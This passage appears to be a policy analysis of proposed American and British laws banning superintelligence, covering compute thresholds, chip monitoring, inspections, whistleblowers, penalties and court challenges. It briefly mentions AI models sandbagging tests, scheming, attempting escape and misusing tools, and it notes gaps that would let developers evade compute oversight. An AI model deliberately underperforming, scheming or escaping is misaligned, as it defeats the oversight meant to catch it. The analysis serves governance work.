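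An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause leaves the law in force but requires someone to reconsider it.

Congress set its 1994 ban on assault weapons to expire after ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Opponents only had to prevent a vote to extend the ban, not show that it had become unnecessary. If a ban on superintelligence had a similar expiry clause, an ordinary deadlock in Congress could make the most dangerous kind of AI legal.

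Temporary bans can also outlive the reasons for them. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, with 55.7% in favour. A national research programme concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no special danger to health or the environment, but parliament kept extending the moratorium, and it was still in force twenty years after the vote. This might be proper by the Statement's standards, since the public was still not satisfied, though the scientists largely were. Someone who supported the moratorium only until researchers had an answer would think it had failed.

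Renewing a ban on superintelligence out of habit is less dangerous than letting it lapse by mistake, because a later legislature can correct a needless renewal. The ban should therefore have regular reviews and no expiry date. Limits on precursors affect far more harmless work, and an expiry date every two or three years would force ministers to justify them again. If one lapsed by mistake, ministers could restore it fairly quickly. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* already lets ministers add precursor skills through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Parliament very rarely rejects such regulations, so the procedure is convenient for tightening the rules but would make it much too easy to lift the main ban.

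Reviews can become routine as well. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's list of prohibited practices, and officials may soon start copying the previous year's answer. A review every three years would leave time for new evidence. At each review, the panel should state what findings would change its mind, and at the next it should report whether anyone has produced them. If the panel recommends lifting the ban, the law should guarantee a vote within a fixed period so that legislative leaders cannot shelve the recommendation.

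The panel should also be free to recommend stricter rules, such as a lower compute threshold when training methods have improved.

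## How could a state detect and stop forbidden development?

Officials would need to find a forbidden project early, because a court order can stop a training run but cannot retrieve every copy of a finished model. They would probably find it by tracking its hardware or by hearing from someone who worked on it.

### How many chips a large run needs

Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies used to train many of the large models of 2024 and 2025, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a training run gets about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each one. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs:

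10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

About 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. The power figures below are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

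At roughly $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost nearly $1 billion, and they would use as much electricity as about 145,000 British homes. A company cannot assemble that much hardware without its chip supplier, builders and electricity network operator knowing. But 320 chips cost about $10 million and fit in one room, and many universities and medium-sized companies own that many.

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of a similar kind. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for almost 18 months, and its other users would notice that they had lost access. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about five days.

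So a state could enforce a threshold of 10^26 by watching fairly few sites. To enforce the 10^24 threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, it would have to know what thousands of computer owners were doing with their machines. If 5,000 organisations had enough chips and five of them were breaking the law, a screening method that caught all five but wrongly flagged 2% of the others would send inspectors to about 100 innocent organisations. That might be tolerable once a year, but not every week. The American bill's threshold of 10^25 falls in between, because orders of 3,200 chips are large but not rare.

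The number of chips needed will also fall as hardware improves. A chip twice as fast would halve every figure in the middle column. Anthony Aguirre, who proposes compute caps in Keep the Future Human, accepts that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters within the limit. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. For example, 8,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a year. Officials therefore need to know how long a customer has run its chips, as well as how many it has.

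Training runs are harder to detect when they are smaller or when a developer splits them among several sites. Further training of an existing model may be harder still to detect, because it can take a small fraction of the compute used to train the original. Anyone who downloads a model like Ergo gets the result of its pretraining without having to repeat it, so a list of large chip orders might never show that someone was retraining it. Hardware checks work best against companies that train very large models from scratch.

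### Watching the suppliers

Section 12 of ControlAI's British draft would let the Home Secretary register suppliers of AI computing capacity, giving priority to the largest. Each registered supplier would keep a list of its customers, recording how much capacity each one has and, as far as the supplier knows, what that capacity is for. Officials could ask for the list at any time. Suppliers would also regularly report their total capacity and the share held by each customer above a set proportion.

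Any supplier, registered or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its chips to commit an offence. British banks and other firms have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, and they file more than 800,000 reports a year, far more than the police can investigate. This problem should be smaller for AI chips because there are far fewer suppliers and the draft would have the government publish guidance on what counts as suspicious.

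A more serious weakness of the returns is that the threshold for reporting a customer is a proportion of the supplier's capacity, so the largest suppliers could have very large customers who are never reported. If ministers set the proportion at 5%, a customer of a company with 500,000 chips could rent just under 25,000 without being reported. In 90 days those chips could perform nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with 5,000 chips, however, would have to report anyone who rented more than 250. A fixed number of chips would be a better threshold.

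The draft also wouldn't require a laboratory with its own data centre to report which models it was training. Ministers could register the laboratory as a supplier, since the draft counts anyone who "controls" the hardware as one. The laboratory would then have to report how many chips it had, but it would have no customers to list. Aguirre's proposal deals with this by requiring developers to report the compute used for every model above 10^25 FLOP, and for any that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second, which would take about 2,500 of the chips described above.

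The British draft lets ministers decide how often suppliers file returns. If returns were due every three months, a 90-day run could begin just after one and be almost over by the next. Sanders's bill on data centres has the same problem. According to the summary on congress.wiki, it would require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and empower it to inspect sites and demand documents. Aguirre also begins with quarterly estimates, though he wants automatic records to replace them. Requiring developers to notify the authority before any run above the threshold would be simpler. Failing to do so would be an offence, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the run was for.

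Aguirre proposes eventually building some of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop after a fixed number of operations unless the authority renewed its permission. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Neither measure would require anyone to read the owner's data. Aguirre thinks a first version could use the hardware in current chips and would need only a handful of companies to cooperate.

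But a meter does not show what the operations are for, so it would enforce a compute threshold much better than a ban on automated AI research. It would also let whoever controlled the permissions switch off other people's computers, and Aguirre expects objections about surveillance.

### Inspectors and insiders

Under section 25 of the British draft, an inspector could enter business premises, demand records and explanations, and require a developer to let officials run and test any AI system. The inspector could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping a record of them. This is useful because a company that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. It would not stop a model from recognising a test and deliberately underperforming.

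The draft lets ministers order an inspection of a registered supplier without any suspicion. In most other cases, they would need reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was developing superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research. The draft omits suspicion that someone is already running a superintelligence, presumably by accident. A laboratory that rents all its chips might also escape routine inspection. The draft allows inspections of anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but section 13 imposes precautions and contains no monitoring obligations.

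The American bill's new department would monitor advanced systems and inspect powerful models before release. Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI would last until the department was fully staffed. The rules would therefore be strictest while the department had the fewest inspectors. The FBI could investigate in the meantime, but it would need people who understand model training.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a government cannot build this kind of expertise in days or even months, so it should start before it needs to intervene. Britain has an advantage because its AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and the draft would let ministers delegate enforcement to a public body.

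Employees can tell officials things that a register of chips would not show, such as why a company started a run and what the early tests found. For example, an inspector who interviewed only OpenAI's leaders in July would not have heard what one team had noticed in May about the agents' misuse of Artifactory.

The British draft would require ministers to set up an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and make retaliation against them a crime. Whistleblowers would get immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A separate scheme would protect people who reported their own accidental breaches, if they had taken the precautions ministers prescribed. It would also reduce the liability of anyone who gave useful information about someone else's offence before coming under investigation.

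Two drafting faults could undermine all this. First, the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the reporting schemes. For up to three months, an engineer could face life imprisonment without any protection for coming forward. Second, the whistleblower's immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, while the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. A court might interpret the phrase generously, but few employees would want to rely on that.

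### What three American states already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that would give a federal enforcement agency some of the information it needs.

| Law | In force | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
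| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar frameworks and incident reports, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law also protects some whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries may be the most valuable part of the law for enforcing a ban on creation, because they cover models the public has never seen.

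None of the three laws forbids anyone from training a model. Under California's law, a company can comply by publishing very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) cites Elon Musk's company xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only cursorily. He expects the Illinois audits to weaken over time, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the law requires only "generally accepted auditing standards". Auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Illinois has no explicit power to make more detailed rules.

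What gets reported depends on what counts as an incident. Bullock summarises the usual definition as the theft of a model's weights, or model behaviour that suggests a catastrophic risk. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, defines an "adverse AI incident" more broadly. According to Congress Docket, the definition includes "scheming behavior" and attempts at it. An enforcement agency would prefer the broader definition, because a model's failed attempt to escape may be the only warning the agency gets.

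Congress could also remove these laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, it would create federal rules on frameworks and audits, and a regulator with a budget of $100 million a year. Bullock calls it the best federal proposal so far but opposes it as written. He also points out that it is unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

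The draft would protect an employee who reported a breach of federal law, but not one who reported a serious danger that was legal. A federal ban would extend that protection to employees who reported forbidden development. It would not help an engineer worried about a model just below the threshold.

### Stopping a project

The British draft gives ministers two ways to stop work before a trial. They could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could halt an activity or the use of particular chips. Ministers could also issue an emergency direction under section 29, which requires no breach. They could renew a direction after six months only if they reviewed the case and gave Parliament their reasons.

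The suspension notice has no time limit, and ministers would not have to explain it to Parliament, so they would have an incentive to use it instead of an emergency direction whenever they could claim that a breach was likely. The drafters should put the same limits on both.

Ministers could also order a company to preserve evidence, including its systems and data, but this could leave a dangerous model on the company's disks for years while the case went through the courts. Ministers could probably use an emergency direction to make the company move the weights somewhere safer, since they can use one to require any step that they consider necessary and proportionate.

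Under the draft, after a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate everything relevant to the offence that someone had used to build or run the system, including weights, partly trained models, datasets, code, research records and hardware. It would then have to order all of this destroyed, except what investigators needed. Destroying the weights makes sense, but an ordinary chip is no more dangerous after a criminal has used it. The draft also makes no exception for innocent owners, so a cloud company could lose a data centre because of what a customer did there. Selling the chips to lawful users, or returning them to an innocent owner, would be more sensible.

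Alex Sobel's "kill switch" amendment would have let the government order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency, according to ControlAI. A shutdown might be the only quick option if officials knew where a rogue system was running but not who was running it. It would also cut off the data centre's other customers, which might include a hospital or a bank.

### The export-control order of June 2026

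On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. The administration was worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest models. The company had to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether, and restored them on 1 July.

An export rule can affect a product inside the United States because American law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. A public AI service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreign users is effectively a ban on public use.

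The order shows that the government can take a leading model off the market very quickly without a new law, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could stop anyone from creating one. Anthropic had already trained and released both models. As Bullock describes it, the order restricted access, which is different from deleting the weights or halting work on a successor. Applying such an order to foreign researchers inside a laboratory could slow the work, but their American colleagues could carry on.

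The government also seems to have acted in a hurry. Bullock writes that the danger apparently took officials by surprise, that they used powers not designed for advanced AI, and that the company had no due process. He considers the legal basis questionable. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime, but companies had no published conditions to meet. Officials with that much discretion can also decide to do nothing. The same administration had set up a voluntary pre-release testing programme under the National Security Agency.

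A ban would need a power that applied before release, with published grounds and a quick appeal. Supporters can still use the June order as a precedent against the objection that no government would ever interrupt a leading company's best product, since this government did so for 19 days.

### The penalties

| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
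| Companies | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forced dissolution |
| Property | Forfeiture and destruction | Possible forfeiture of intellectual property and assets |

The British penalties also apply to automated AI research. If an offence continues, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. Over a 90-day training run, these fines would total no more than about 1.2% of annual turnover.

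Turnover is a poor basis for fining a company that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A British company in the same position could be fined at most £18 million, less than 1% of that sum, so losing its models would matter far more to it than the fine.

The draft makes it a lesser offence to ignore the precautions that ministers prescribe, but its section on penalties refers to the wrong subsection. A defendant could therefore argue that the offence carries no penalty.

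The American bill's sponsors call their sanction for companies the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Prosecutors may hesitate to seek that penalty. In 2002 a criminal conviction completed the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. Federal prosecutors afterwards used settlements that let a company survive much more often. A legislature that wants prosecutors to act should give them penalties between a warning and dissolution, such as a large fine or the loss of permission to train models.

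Sanders's Senate office compares the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits one federal offence, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. But since 2004, anyone who knowingly takes part in making an atomic weapon without authority has faced at least 25 years in prison. That offence is the more obvious equivalent, so the AI penalty is milder by comparison, though it also covers people who were only reckless.

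The two proposals also differ on which employees could go to prison. According to Tom's Guide, the American sentences for recklessness would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting without a company. The British draft treats anyone who takes part in an offence as having committed it. A junior engineer would have a defence only if she proved that she did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The judge would consider her seniority only when deciding the sentence.

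### Would people hide what they had done?

Criminologists have fairly consistently found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin, who reviewed the research in 2013, found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. Company executives may calculate more carefully than burglars, but they too would have more to fear from a 50% chance of five years in prison, which averages two and a half years, than from a 5% chance of 20 years, which averages one. More inspectors would therefore probably deter companies better than longer sentences.

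The British draft also gives people who have already committed the main offence a reason to hide it. Obstructing an inspector or concealing records carries at most two years in prison, while developing superintelligence carries up to life. A director who expected an inspector to find proof would risk a shorter sentence by refusing entry. Raising the maximum sentence for obstruction would help, as would letting the court treat a refusal as evidence of the main offence.

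Severe penalties may also discourage people from reporting dangers they did not create deliberately. Suppose an engineer tests a new coding model and finds that it has become much better at hacking. Because the draft presumes a substantial risk from any such improvement, her test result could help convict her. The self-reporting scheme should protect her if her company followed the prescribed precautions, but she would have less protection if it did not, even though the danger would then be greater.

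American aviation is better at getting people to report their own violations. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Pilots face much lighter penalties than life imprisonment, so AI engineers might need a firmer promise of leniency before they came forward.

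Severe penalties can also make people more willing to talk. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation began, and to its employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The threat of prison probably helped, because immunity is more attractive when the penalty is harsher and only one company can have immunity. The British scheme offers informers only a "reduction of liability" and lets ministers decide how much. The American sponsors' release, as the Orlando Advocate published it, lists penalties but mentions no leniency for anyone who confesses.

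So far, the prospect of prison has not stopped AI workers from speaking publicly. But those who endorsed the American bill in the Los Angeles Times were supporting a proposal and had no crime to admit.

People also keep quiet when they face no punishment. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had raised the alarm publicly. A World Health Organization committee later recommended a confidential way to report such research. A state should set up a similar channel for AI before its offences take effect, and guarantee immunity to the first insider who reports a project.

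## Would courts uphold such a law?

An American AI company would probably challenge a ban in court before prosecutors had charged anyone. Judges can suspend a law while they decide whether it is constitutional, and such cases often take more than a year. A large training run takes about three months, so a company could finish a forbidden model during the suspension even if it later lost the case.

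In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect a licensing system to survive legal challenges. But they warn that if the Constitution protects AI development as speech, an outright ban comes close to censorship in advance, which American courts almost never allow. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted a treaty against superintelligence, so he has reason to want such laws to survive.

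### Is training a model speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued under the First Amendment and won. The judges held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeal court did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. The ruling does not bind other courts, because the appeal court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

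Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. Engineers publish and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects them. It probably doesn't protect a model's weights, since people don't read those to learn what others think. A ban on creation mainly restricts running the algorithm on thousands of chips to produce the weights. That looks more like operating a machine than speaking, though a company would answer that the machine's purpose is to produce language.

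If judges gave training some protection, the result would depend on which test they applied. A law that targets particular subjects or opinions faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and few laws pass. A law that limits speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit. Mark and Scher point out that courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important interests.

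Courts would probably apply the easier test to a compute limit, because the limit applies whatever the developer wants the model to talk about. In January 2025, the Supreme Court used that test and unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose about 170 million American users. The Court relied largely on the government's prediction that China might misuse the users' data. The free-speech challenge to a compute limit therefore seems weak, and so does Mark and Scher's comparison with censorship, as long as the law doesn't restrict papers or source code.

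The American bill's list of precursor traits is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, because false statements are not automatically outside the amendment's protection. A ban on any model that can deceive people would also cover a model that writes a swindler's lines for a play. A court would probably strike out the deception trait or interpret it narrowly.

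The trait concerning weapons might also face strict scrutiny, since such a model is dangerous partly because of the content of its answers, but it would have a much better chance of surviving. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, although nobody had shown that the lessons would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher thought the same reasoning would cover AI that helps people make biological weapons. They were less confident about loss of control, which some judges might have found too abstract in 2025. Government lawyers could now cite the Hugging Face break-in as a concrete example.

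### Who may write the definitions?

Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let an agency fill in the details if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for breaking this rule only in 1935. Criminal laws can also satisfy the rule. In 1991 the Court unanimously upheld a statute that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, so that manufacturing a substance Congress had never named became a crime.

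The American bill itself defines superintelligence and leaves safety rules to the new department, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail. A president acting without Congress would face a separate obstacle, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to restrict model development in general. A new statute would provide that authority, whereas an order under older powers, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, is easier to challenge in court.

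The department still could not settle every doubt about the statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. If the department announced that "most domains" meant 60 fields out of 100, a judge could disagree, unless Congress had expressly given the department the power to define the phrase.

Making such a rule would also be slow. White House officials can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets up to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or answer the comments. On Epoch's 2024 estimate, the compute needed for a given ability halves in about the same time, so a threshold could be twice as high as it should be on the day it took effect. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive both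 the reviews and the comment period. But without public comments, officials might not learn that a draft rule accidentally covered hospitals, and a court can annul a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

### Is the crime clear enough?

American courts will not enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to make up the standard. This rule is probably the most serious threat to the American bill.

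The closest precedent is from 2015, when the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime and then guess how dangerous that would be. It did not object to the word "risk" itself, since juries often judge how risky a defendant's actions were.

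The American bill's "could lead to" test for precursors, which Reason quotes, raises a similar problem. If that phrase covers traits outside the list of six, jurors would have to decide whether a model could lead to a system that nobody has built. Experts disagree about whether any model could, so a court would probably strike out the phrase.

The six listed traits are safer from a vagueness challenge. Courts usually reject such a challenge from someone whose own conduct the law plainly covers, so a company whose model breaks into networks unaided could not avoid liability by arguing that the deception trait might cover a program that bluffs at board games. Judges can also uphold a vague law by reading it narrowly. In 2010 the Supreme Court limited the federal crime of depriving others of "honest services" to bribery and kickbacks, and it could similarly limit "deceive humans" to fraud. But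 Congress had passed the honest-services law in 1988, so its scope had been unclear for 22 years.

### Compensation and hearings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Mark and Scher note that a developer might claim compensation for the money it had spent on a model, but leave open whether the claim would succeed.

Older cases favour the government when it destroys something dangerous. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars because the trees carried a disease that ruined nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held in 1928 that the state did not have to pay for the trees' value. In 2015, however, the Court required payment when a federal programme made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. A government that deleted a dangerous model would therefore have a stronger defence than one that confiscated the model and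 used it.

A company that trained a superintelligence after the ban took effect would have almost no claim to compensation. A company that had lawfully built a model with one of the listed traits would have a stronger claim, because the bill would make possessing that model illegal. A court would consider how much value the owner lost and what it could reasonably have expected when it invested. Sanders's Senate office describes removing dangerous capabilities from some systems instead of destroying them, which would reduce the owner's loss and therefore its claim. It is uncertain whether such a claim would succeed, but losing would be expensive for the government because leading models are among their owners' most valuable assets.

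A company would also be entitled to a fair procedure. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. The same rule would probably protect a company that held a federal charter to develop AI. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless the agency renews them.

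In an emergency, the government can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled food without hearing from its owner first. An official could presumably shut down a dangerous model on the same basis, but should seal the weights until the hearing rather than delete them, because a judge who later ruled against the shutdown could not undo the deletion.

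### Making the research secret

A ban on training would do little to stop people from publishing methods that help others train a forbidden system. Congress could try to classify those methods, as it did with nuclear weapons research.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted "all data" on the manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works at a university and has never seen a government document. Congress loosened the restrictions in 1954 to help the nuclear power industry, but kept them for weapons and extended them to weapon design.

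Only one court has directly tested the Atomic Energy Act's limits on publishing nuclear weapons information against the First Amendment. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter covering much of the same material, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

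The Pentagon Papers case of 1971 is a much greater obstacle. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher apply this test to AI research and thought in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet it, because nobody had shown AI causing destruction on that scale.

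The incidents of 2026 support restricting publication less than they support banning training. They show that a model can do harm, but a paper on efficient training harms nobody until someone applies it for months on thousands of chips, so the damage is neither direct nor immediate. Courts would probably strike down a general rule that advanced AI research is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. The government would have a stronger case against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, or a method that let someone build one on a few machines within days.

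Secrecy can work when a single result matters. In 1940, physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But AI researchers have already published most of the basic methods, and a competitor can test a new idea without any material as scarce as heavy water.

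### Recklessness

The American bill and the British draft both punish recklessness, and the main difference is whether the defendant has to have noticed the risk.

Unless a statute provides otherwise, American courts usually interpret recklessness in federal criminal law as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Under the American bill, prosecutors would therefore have to show that an executive knew of the danger, probably using emails and test results. An executive who never considered the danger would usually not be convicted, but one who deliberately avoided learning about it might be.

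Under section 8 of ControlAI's British draft, an executive who never considered the risk would also be guilty if a reasonable person in the same position would have considered it. English criminal law has mostly moved away from this approach. In 2003 the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, because they had not realised that a fire they started would spread. They had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Parliament may still choose the stricter standard, and it is easier to justify for AI companies than for children, since a company can employ people to look for risks.

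The presumptions in section 8 are harder to defend. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a listed skill. If the developer also broke a rule on precautions in a way materially connected to that risk, this is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a small company forgets to filter hacking manuals out of its training data, and its coding model gets better at breaking into networks. The prosecution could prove both parts of the reckless offence from those facts, without evidence that the model was anywhere near superintelligence. The company could offer evidence that it had been careful. But the draft does not say that a defendant may dispute the first presumption, so a court might treat it as conclusive.

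An American court would not allow that presumption, because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime, and the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that a judge may not make jurors presume one. But the European Convention on Human Rights accepts presumptions within reasonable limits. British judges, who must interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention where they can, would probably let the company contest the presumption. They could also lighten the burden of proof in the draft's defence for employees, so that a junior engineer would only have to produce some evidence of innocence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

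### What British judges can do

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If they cannot reconcile it with Convention rights, they can declare it incompatible, but it stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. In December 2004 the Law Lords made such a declaration about a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Parliament replaced the law three months later, and most of the men held under it remained in detention until then.

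A complaint about vagueness would be weaker in Britain than in America. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a French supermarket manager's conviction for selling medicines without a licence, although the law did not make clear which products were medicines. The court expected people in business to take care and get legal advice, and AI companies can do both.

The draft has no compensation clause. The Convention normally requires reasonable payment when a state takes property, but not when it confiscates the tools of a crime. The draft orders destruction only after a conviction, so the owner most likely to win compensation is an innocent cloud company whose chips a customer misused. When Parliament banned most handguns in 1997, it paid people who surrendered them but did not pay dealers for lost business.

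The law could also face a free speech challenge. Someone who publishes a better training method might be recklessly "facilitating" superintelligence, and the draft does not exempt publication. A British court would probably interpret the offence narrowly to protect ordinary scientific papers, but researchers would not know until a court decided a case.

### The power to extend the lists

British judges have more power over ministers than over Parliament, because they can quash regulations that go beyond what an Act allows. This matters for the ControlAI draft, which lets the Home Secretary add to its lists of precursors. Adding a skill extends the main offence, because anyone who sets out to improve that skill would count as facilitating superintelligence.

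A skill can be added only if greater proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded" as a sign of being close to superintelligence. A court could use this test to quash a ban on models that write political satire, but it would find it much harder to quash a ban on models that are good at programming or long-term planning. Both abilities are plausible signs of progress towards superintelligence, and adding either would make most advanced AI development a crime.

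Both Houses of Parliament must approve any added skill. The drafters apparently wanted the same check for accelerants, the research aims that the draft forbids, but section 6 refers to the wrong subsection. Under the literal wording, a new accelerant would go through the default procedure, in which regulations stand unless one of the Houses votes them down. The Commons last voted one down in 1979. Unless the subsection number is corrected, a minister could create a new crime with a possible life sentence without a vote in Parliament.

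The draft controls ministers more closely when they prescribe precautions than when they add a new skill or accelerant, although breaking the rules on precautions is only a lesser offence. Before prescribing precautions, ministers must give Parliament a statement explaining which dangers the precautions address, how each one would help, and why the rules go no further than necessary. They must review it at least every six months. Before issuing an emergency direction, they must consider its effect on lawful work and whether a milder measure would be enough. They have no similar duties when they add a skill or accelerant. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires ministers to consult an expert council before they ban another drug, and the draft could require the same for AI.

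### Drafting a law that would survive

Most of these weaknesses have a remedy, but the remedies usually leave something dangerous outside the law.

| Drafting choice | Challenge it would weaken | What the law would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid training and running models, but leave papers and source code alone | Free speech | People who publish instructions for a forbidden system |
| Use a closed list of traits, each with a test and a minimum score | Vagueness | New dangerous skills, and models that hide their ability in tests |
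| Let officials add a trait for one year, after which the legislature must enact it | Delegation and ministerial discretion | A lasting danger, if the legislature is deadlocked |
| Require awareness of the risk for the main offence, with a lesser offence of failing to test | Presumption of innocence | Severe punishment for people who never looked |

The closed list is the largest concession, because nobody knows which ability will turn out to matter. It is probably still worth having in the United States, where a court might otherwise suspend the precursor rules entirely. The one-year power to add traits would partly make up for abilities the list misses. Britain could keep a more general test, since its courts cannot strike down the Act.

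Compensating companies for models they had built lawfully would not narrow the ban, but it could encourage them to finish as many models as possible before the law took effect. The legislature should therefore pay only for models that existed on the day the bill was introduced.

Congress should also state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes out one part. Otherwise, a judge who struck out the deception trait would have to guess whether Congress would still have wanted the ban on hacking systems.

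## Can one country's ban work if others keep building?

Even a ban that survived every court challenge would apply only within one country's jurisdiction. Perhaps the most common objection to the bills of 2026 is that other countries would keep building, so a country that imposed a ban alone would give up a great deal and protect nobody.

The objection is especially hard to answer for someone who accepts Browne's case for a ban. If a superintelligence built anywhere could destroy everyone, stopping work in one country would only change where the disaster starts. In the meantime, researchers would emigrate, companies would have to buy their best AI from abroad, and the security services would face attackers with better tools than their own. A lone ban might also leave the work to developers whose governments worry less about the danger.

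How much of this is true depends on which country imposes the ban.

### If the United States bans it

Most of the leading developers are American, so an American ban would at least stop them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a lone American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Epoch AI similarly found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Trump claimed a larger lead after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. He told reporters that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But he was explaining why he would not slow down, so he had a reason to make the lead sound large.

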